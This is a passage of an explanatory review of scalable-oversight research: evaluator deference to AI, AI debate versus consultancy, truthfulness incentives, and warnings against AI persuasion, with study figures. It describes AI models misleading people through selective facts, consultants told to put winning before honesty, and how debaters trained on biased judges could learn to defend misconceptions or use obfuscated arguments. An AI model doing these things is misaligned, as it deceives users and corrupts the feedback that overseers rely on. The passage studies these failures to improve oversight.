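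An instruction to use only accurate information greatly reduced GPT-4o's effect on belief when promoting a theory, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. In some conversations, the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly did this without that instruction, and belief fell by 14 points when researchers told it to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory as told, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

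Only about 6% of the claims behind the remaining 4.6 points were plainly false. The model misled people mostly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. An annotator who checked every statement in such an answer could therefore find nearly all of them correct and still approve a false conclusion.

After people had talked with the version without safeguards, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. To do this, Costello and colleagues needed to know that the first AI had misled people and which of its claims to correct. An evaluator normally sees only the answer, although debate between AIs is meant to show her the other side as well.

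## Evaluators who know that the model is usually right

The quiz takers who chatted with Claude knew that their partner might not be helpful, and Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time. People who check the output of a good AI model, by contrast, know that the model is usually right, which can lead them to accept its mistakes.

Two biases can have this effect. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

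In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023.

### Hard questions and a chatbot

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They could not use the internet. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and gave each person three it had got right and one it had got wrong.

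People got about 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so a participant who simply copied its answers would have beaten the average. Recchia and colleagues' figures imply roughly the following totals:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 576 | 192 |
| Participant ended up right | 473 (82%) | 72 (38%) |

People failed to accept about 103 of the model's right answers and rejected 72 of its wrong ones, so they were right about 41% of the times they departed from its answer. Departing from the model's answer improves a person's score only if she is right in more than half of those cases. People lost a net 31 answers this way, which accounts for the four-point gap between their score of 71% and the model's 75%.

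This result is common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that when an AI was better than the people working with it, the people and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone.

### Why copying the model is not oversight

An evaluator who always follows the model approves all of its answers, right or wrong, so her discrimination is zero even though she scores 75%. The participants scored lower, but they approved 82% of right answers and at most 62% of wrong ones, a discrimination of about 20 points. Their verdicts, unlike hers, contain some information about which answers to reward.

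Copying also leaves every mistake in place, and training can make mistakes harder to find, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about research done by AI systems. Participants also had good reason to trust the model, because the researchers had checked its answers, but someone evaluating a new model on a new kind of task may trust it just as much because it did well on older tasks.

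Some participants caught errors by asking good questions. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20, the model supported the right answer this time, so the participant only had to follow it. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The remaining 12 included slips and lucky guesses. Careful questioning therefore exposed only about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers, and would probably expose fewer if the model were consistently wrong or good at hiding its errors.

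### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have found that people show less confirmation bias when they explicitly consider that the opposite might be true. Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this by giving half the participants two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began to chat.

They measured deference by how far people's probabilities moved towards the model's original answer, using *log-odds*. For a probability *p*, these are

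$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

People who saw no arguments moved 1.60 units of log-odds towards the model's answer, and those who saw both arguments moved 1.07. Each unit multiplies the odds by the same amount. Someone who began at 50% would end at 83% after seeing no arguments and at 74% after seeing both.

Seeing both arguments also made people more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned test found no significant benefit. One reason is that each person had only one question on which doubting the model could help and three on which it could hurt.

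The arguments also worsened *calibration*, which is how well people's stated probabilities match how often they are right. The Brier score, which is higher when people are confidently wrong or needlessly unsure, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who saw no arguments were more confident in the model, and that this confidence usually improved their scores because the model was usually right. An evaluator who trusts the model too much on the questions where it fails can therefore still score better on calibration across all questions.

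### Paying for better answers

In the first study, half the participants knew about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the model.

But participants could earn the bonus only if GPT-3.5, imitating how they questioned the model, improved its own accuracy by ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Their own correct answers did not count towards it. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person's conversations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The reward was small and uncertain, and it depended on something participants could hardly judge, so this is a weak test of whether paying for accuracy works.

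The second study happened to offer a better incentive to its second wave of participants, who received a bonus of $15 for each right answer. Among people who received the model's answer and no other help, accuracy was 74% in both waves. The instructions also changed between waves, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the money. Still, the result agrees with *Bias in the Loop*, where bonuses for the best annotators made no meaningful difference. A bonus can make evaluators try harder, but extra effort may not help those who don't know how to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

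### Twenty minutes of online research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people better conditions for checking the model's answers. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in much the same fields as before. Each person gave a first guess, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave a second estimate, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. The model was again right 75% of the time.

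The research helped on average. Among participants without the list, it multiplied the odds they gave to the right answer by 2.2. But it also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, even in the wave where participants earned $15 for each right answer. Over the whole procedure, people moved 0.72 log-odds less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough to reject most errors.

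One question shows how checking an explanation can mislead. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by one word. GPT-4's explanation began by translating the opening words, which both options shared. A participant who looked up those words and found the explanation correct might well have trusted it more, even though this check gave no evidence about which option was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

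They interpret the result as confirmation bias, but rising confidence in a wrong answer doesn't always mean that someone has reasoned badly. Suppose an evaluator is rightly 75% sure that the model's answer is correct, then checks one of its supporting claims. If such claims hold up in 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, finding that this one holds up should raise her confidence to 78%, even if the answer is wrong. Showing bias would require comparing people who did the research after seeing the model's answer with similar people who did it without seeing the answer.

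Only ten people in the study worked without any AI help. They got 73% right, about the same as those with the model's answer, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for those who saw only the model's answer. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The model's answer may have helped weak participants and held back strong ones, pulling everyone's scores towards the model's own 75%. If so, evaluators would share the model's mistakes, and a majority vote would not remove them. But the researchers did not assign these ten people at random, and ten is too few to confirm this effect.

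The list of things to look up did not help. Participants who received it got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others, and in the first wave they did significantly worse. They were just as easily convinced by the model's wrong answers but less convinced by its right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

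The peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), describes the first study as preliminary and says that the results apply only to the simple methods tested. A method in which two AIs answer each other, for example, might help an evaluator more.

### Knowing the answer already

These results were surprising because an earlier experiment had gone much better. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered four-option questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and others from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. People had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question.

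| Accuracy | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model did about ten points better than the model alone, which seemed to show that people could supervise a model that knew more than they did. But the study had only ten participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded two who had outperformed the model without its help. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody can do in ordinary use, though participants' accuracy barely improved over time.

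Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. One might have expected the opposite if cross-examining the model were the main reason people succeeded. The researchers suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model.

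A simple calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, recognises which ones they are, and copies a model with accuracy *m* on the rest. Together they score

$$k + (1-k)m$$

which beats the model by *k*(1 − *m*). People who knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 57% alone, as the participants did. With a model that is right 65.6% of the time, they would reach 80%, more than the 75% that participants actually achieved. The calculation is generous, because the model probably did worse on questions that people couldn't answer. But it shows that they could have beaten the model without detecting a single flaw in its reasoning.

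This advantage shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would add only about two points. They would add even less if the model already knew everything they knew, which Recchia and colleagues tried to ensure by choosing specialised subjects.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have sent more messages because a question was hard, and Bowman and colleagues' participants reported that cross-examination helped them. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the success on the reading questions, where nobody knew the stories in advance and the number of messages made no difference. There, people could check the model's claims by asking it for quotations and searching the story for them, which the people questioning GPT-3.5 in the later study could not do.

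### Deference to newer models

More recent studies also find that people defer to AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an explanation from a language model relied more on an AI's answers and detected fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who viewed AI more favourably left more of its wrong labels uncorrected, though over half of all annotators did not answer the attitude survey.

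In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a method similar to considering the opposite. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they gave people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct.

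The best results come from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

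Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences:

- The AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together made raters much more accurate when the verdict was right (86%, compared with 71.3% without help), but significantly less accurate when it was wrong.
- Two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts did not mislead raters, but did not help them either.
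- Search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, raters scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who had only the evidence. Withholding the AI's conclusion seems to have let people use the evidence it found without adopting its mistakes. This is more promising than giving them arguments for both sides, which reduced deference in both this study and Recchia and colleagues' first one but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

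The method also depends on knowing when the model is likely to be wrong. When Xu and colleagues gave people GPT-5-mini's least confident answers across a wider range of tasks, overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On tasks about detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong.

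Even the evidence-only method stopped helping once raters had more practice. In a later round, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, the AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and its full output, with a verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate than having no help. A tool that helps new raters may need testing again after they have gained experience.

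## Judges with false beliefs about COVID-19, and debate between AIs

An evaluator who reads only one persuasive answer doesn't see the case against it. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read arguments for both answers deferred less to the model, but neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims before a judge decides between them.

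### Why an opponent might protect the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to win such debates. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a large range. The judge can't count them all, but can check whether any one number is prime. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the numbers up to 1,000. She must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is false, and her opponent Bob points to a false one. Alice must then split that half the same way. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, which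 the judge checks.

The judge therefore needs to examine only a tiny part of the evidence, but she must be able to check that part. Irving and colleagues note that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

Debate might also fail because of the judge's biases. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell worry that a judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to listen to the reasons it is wrong. They expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses, perhaps with a threshold of ability above which it works and below which it fails. If honest debaters win 55% of the time before a certain judge, honesty earns more reward and training will strengthen it, but if they win only 45% of the time, training will produce better liars. They call the threshold an intuition and add that it could vary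 widely between questions.

Simple misunderstandings can also make debate fail. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two experts, one honest and one lying, debated a problem in theoretical computer science before a layperson. She believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed her mistake. In a second debate, on a different problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert.

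### Debates about a story

Much of the early experimental work used QuALITY, the reading test in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. They tried a freer format in which debaters could quote the story and the judge could respond between turns. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that non-experts judging debates reached up to 88% accuracy on QuALITY questions.

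In these later experiments, the judges could not read the story. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read it, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from debaters finding relevant passages. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found smaller gains or none when weaker AI models judged stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic problems, which the judges could see in full.

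### Sceptical and mainstream judges

These studies did not examine what judges already believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptical of the scientific consensus, believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

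Judges each read a claim, such as that pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness, and said whether it was true and how sure they were. They then had three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o and answered again. In debate sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In *consultancy* sessions, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The AIs could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, and were told to put winning ahead of honesty. Judges could question them but had no access to the scientific papers that settled the claims. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

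| Judges' accuracy | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. These figures are the percentage-point gaps between judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Compared with their first answers, both groups were about seven points more accurate after debate. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

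The sceptics' 4.7-point gap is also not statistically significant (p = 0.2 in the text, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much debate outperformed consultancy (p = 0.13). The results therefore don't establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

Sceptics began only two to four points behind, so their general views were a poor guide to whether they were wrong about a particular claim. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Someone who distrusts all masks may readily agree, while someone who believes in masks may hesitate. A judge's first answer is better evidence of what she believed about the claim.

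### What one adviser can do

The consultancy sessions show how strongly a single adviser could influence the judges:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges abandoned about half of their correct answers when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. They corrected about three quarters of their mistakes when a consultant argued for the right one, so good arguments often persuaded people who held a false belief.

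Before hearing from the consultants, judges gave the same answer as 62% of those who were right and 39% of those who were wrong, a gap of 23 points. Afterward, they agreed with 183 of the 218 consultants who were right (84%) and 144 of the 230 who were wrong (63%), a gap of 21 points. The consultants had therefore raised agreement from 50% to 73% without making judges any better at telling right from wrong. Claude had much the same effect on the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

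Judges sided with the right debater 70.1% of the time and the wrong one 29.9% of the time. Discrimination, the difference between these rates, was therefore about 40 percentage points after debate, up from 26 before it.

For mainstream judges, this improvement over consultancy came from protecting correct answers. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply the following rates:

| Mainstream judges | Consultancy | Debate |
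|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that became wrong | 36% | 13% |
| Wrong first answers that became right | 42% | 43% |

Debate corrected no more of the mainstream judges' mistakes than a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When a consultant argued for the right answer, it corrected 77.5% of these judges' mistakes. Having an opponent thus seems to make the honest side less persuasive as well as the dishonest one. That trade-off is reasonable when nobody knows which adviser is honest, but a poor one when somebody does.

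Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. Across both groups of judges, debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong first answers that judges were less than 40% sure of, but only a third of those they were at least 70% sure of. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident mistakes, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

If Irving and Askell are right that the threshold varies by question, these judges fall below it when they are confidently wrong. An honest debater would lose two thirds of its debates before them, so a system trained on their verdicts would do better by defending the misconception. It would only have to learn which misconceptions are popular, not what each judge believes. Honest debaters could still win 70% of debates overall, and that average would hide the problem, just as average ratings hid the few gullible users in Williams and colleagues'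 simulations.

Debate made judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

### Different judges, and judges with borrowed beliefs

All 68 judges in Rahman and colleagues' study did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from the judges being more careful, or having already learned that the AI could mislead them. Accuracy before the discussion was only 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions, so the chosen judges did not know much more about the claims, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments.

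The researchers also had GPT-4o judge debates in the role of individual participants, giving it each person's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o judged debates correctly up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues suggest that AI judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI systems.

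However, an instruction to distrust vaccines doesn't remove what a model has learned about them, so this is weak evidence that debate works on judges with false beliefs. The personas didn't match people's verdicts closely either. They agreed with the corresponding person in 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are usually right. The personas' higher accuracy may be useful, but it can't be attributed to their similarity to the people.

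### Does the method reward telling the truth?

Consultancy is easy to beat because half the time its judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, while a debate judge always hears the case for the right one too. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judges' accuracy is the wrong measure. A judge who believes everything an AI tells her will be very accurate if the AI is usually honest, but she gives it no reason to stay honest.

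They propose to measure how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> the probability that she gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one instead. The *agent score difference* is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

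In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced logarithms with a version based on Brier scores, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is enormous. Their formula for this version simplifies to

$$-(p_T-1)^2 - p_F^2 + p_T^2 + (p_F-1)^2 = 2(p_T - p_F)$$

This is twice the discrimination used here, which is the difference between belief in a truthful AI and belief in a lying one. An AI trained on the judge's verdicts has an incentive to tell the truth only if this number is above zero.

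The measure can also be applied to the judge's unaided opinion, which rewards an AI for saying what she already thinks. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultancy gave an AI slightly less incentive to be truthful than the judges' initial answers did (21 points of discrimination against 23). Debate gave it more incentive than the initial answers did (40 points against 26), so debate's advantage does not depend on the comparison with consultancy, which is a weak baseline. The doubts about how the researchers chose the judges still apply.

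Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing:

| Method | Agent score difference (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge without help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions (a simple imitation of RLHF) | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The researchers conclude that being able to question the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. Different instructions could also have contributed, because only the AIs that gave a single argument were told that an opponent would argue the other side. The judge did modestly better with debate than unaided, and the researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration.

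### Debate as a source of reward

Training on debate would require the judge's verdicts to be accurate enough to serve as reward. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A model called the proposer solved each problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison method, called consultancy, the proposer argued alone. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, which makes this a fairer comparison than a version of consultancy that assigns the wrong answer half the time.

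They scored verdicts by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is 41%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

The last column below shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem for themselves.

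| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

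Debate helped in three of the five pairings, though the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three, judges' false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right solutions as before. False approvals are the more harmful error for training. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not match debate's results, so more text and computing power alone don't explain the gain.

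In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. These judges also checked less once they had a critic's opinion, and often summarised the disagreement without settling it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge tests what the critic says. This explanation is plausible, but with only five pairings they could not fully separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

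In these tasks, the judge could always check something. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on an input, the judge can trace what the program does with it. The COVID-19 judges had only the arguments and quotations from sources they couldn't read in full. An annotator with a search engine falls in between, and would probably gain most from a critic that names a specific error. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

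A single criticism worked nearly as well as a debate. When the researchers removed the later rounds, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict as they did after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. An annotation company could therefore show evaluators an answer and one critique at much lower cost, once it had tested that the critic was better than the evaluators and that the evaluators checked the critic's claims.

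### Debaters that have not learned to win

The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study followed instructions to win but had not been trained to. Irving and Askell had warned that such tests can make debate look more reliable than it is. Honest debaters may win only because the liars lack practice, and more practised liars might later beat them.

Some evidence suggests that more skilled debaters help judges reach the truth. Khan and colleagues found that judges answered more accurately when debaters were more persuasive, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that judges tended more strongly to reward truthful answers when debaters were more capable. But the stronger debaters in these experiments were better at arguing for either side, whereas training against a particular judge could favour the dishonest side if that judge has weaknesses that only a dishonest debater can exploit.

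A dishonest debater might learn to give a long, complicated argument whose flaw is hard to find. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the reasoning fails. This problem of *obfuscated arguments* came up in earlier debates between people about physics. Michael and colleagues discuss it but leave it to future work on harder questions.

Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of verdicts and did not train a model on them. Kenton and colleagues (2026) did train a model with debate, on competition-style mathematics, and reported that this reduced the model's exploitation of its judge. Their judge was an AI system, and it may not have had the kind of confident false beliefs that the COVID-19 judges usually kept after a debate.

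## Warnings, inoculation and live advice against AI persuasion

Debate protects a judge by having a second AI argue against the first. Psychologists who study persuasion and misinformation have more often tried to prepare the listener, for example with a warning or a short game about manipulation. These defences take little effort to use, and several make people harder to persuade. But an evaluator who is harder to persuade may also reject more correct answers, so her feedback isn't necessarily better.

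### What a defence has to improve

A warning about persuasive AI can lead evaluators to approve fewer wrong answers without strengthening the training incentive to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones before the warning, and 70% and 30% after it. They now approve two fifths fewer wrong answers, but they also approve fewer right ones, so the gap between the two approval rates is still 40 percentage points.

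When evaluators compare two answers, general suspicion matters even less. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If a warning lowers her opinion of every answer by the same amount *w*, the difference becomes

$$(r(A) - w) - (r(B) - w) = r(A) - r(B)$$

and she chooses exactly as she would have without the warning. To help training, a warning has to lower her opinion of wrong answers more than her opinion of right ones. That could happen if wrong answers owed more of their approval to persuasive writing than right answers did.

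A defence can help users and still do nothing for training, because users and AI developers have different interests. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI whether she can remove a wall. If half of all answers are right, 64% of the answers people approve before the warning are right, compared with 70% of those they approve after it. The warning makes her somewhat less likely to act on bad advice, but she also ignores more good advice.

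### Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them

*Forewarning* means telling people, before they hear a message, that someone will try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn pooled the experiments on forewarning in 2003. The effect of a warning depends on *persuasion knowledge*, which is what people know about how and why others try to influence them. Friestad and Wright set out this idea in 1994 in a model of how people cope with persuasion attempts. In their model, people resist more once they recognise that the other party intends to persuade them, as when a customer realises that a friendly stranger is selling insurance.

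*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, tested this intervention on conversations with AI. In two studies, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political topic, talked with an AI instructed to change those views, and then gave their views again. The AI argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person began near the middle.

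Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced and may present only one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second study, a third group also learned which side their AI would argue for.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| AI | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4.5 |
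| Topic | Housing policy | One of 15 political questions |
| Effect of the general warning on attitude change (0 to 100 scale) | −1.8 points | −3.2 points (p = 0.053) |
| Effect of also revealing the AI's side | Not tested | −3.5 points (p = 0.046) |

Orchinik and Rand estimate that, across topics, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This is an average of percentages. The average reduction in points was 2.1, only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The two methods probably weight topics differently depending on how much people moved, so the 48% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The evidence that the warnings had some effect is much stronger. Revealing the AI's side had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning.

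Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 more among people who read a warning than among those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand see this as a sign that the protection was fairly specific to political persuasion. But general trust is a poor test of whether people can tell an honest adviser from one trying to persuade them. Every AI in the study had instructions to persuade, so the results don't show whether people who had read the warning would also have resisted an honest adviser. The researchers leave that question to future work, and add that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes.

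In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones, according to *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023).

A warning that halved an AI's influence might improve feedback only slightly. The quiz takers who talked with Claude approved 82.4% of right answers and 44.9% of wrong ones, compared with 70.2% and 29.8% for people working alone. If a warning had halved Claude's influence in both directions, the rates would have been 76.3% and 37.4%, and the gap between them would have risen from 37.5 points to 39.

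A warning like this only moves an evaluator back towards her unaided judgement. That is useful when an AI has made her judgement worse, but when the AI has improved it, as debate did for judges of COVID-19 claims, the warning would remove part of the benefit.

### Labelling text as AI-made

A label tells readers that an AI wrote a text but doesn't suggest that the AI had a motive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

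The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and labeling who wrote them made no significant difference. People told that an AI was the author moved 0.1 points more than those given no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Older participants, however, responded less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label.

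Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so their experiment could not show whether a label helps people reject false claims. They also suggest that labels may have had little effect because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which people find credible whoever wrote them.

Other research on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, the AI label reduced persuasiveness only minimally when messages suited the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because of what researchers measured, since people can rate a message as less persuasive and still change their minds by the same amount.

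Labelling answers as AI-written is of little use in training anyway, because annotators and chatbot users already know that an AI wrote them. Labelling a claim as false gives them more information. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), a British experiment with 2,430 people, found that "false" tags reduced engagement with misinformation in a simulated social media feed. But a developer who could already tag false answers correctly wouldn't need evaluators to find them.

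### Inoculation, from McGuire to YouTube

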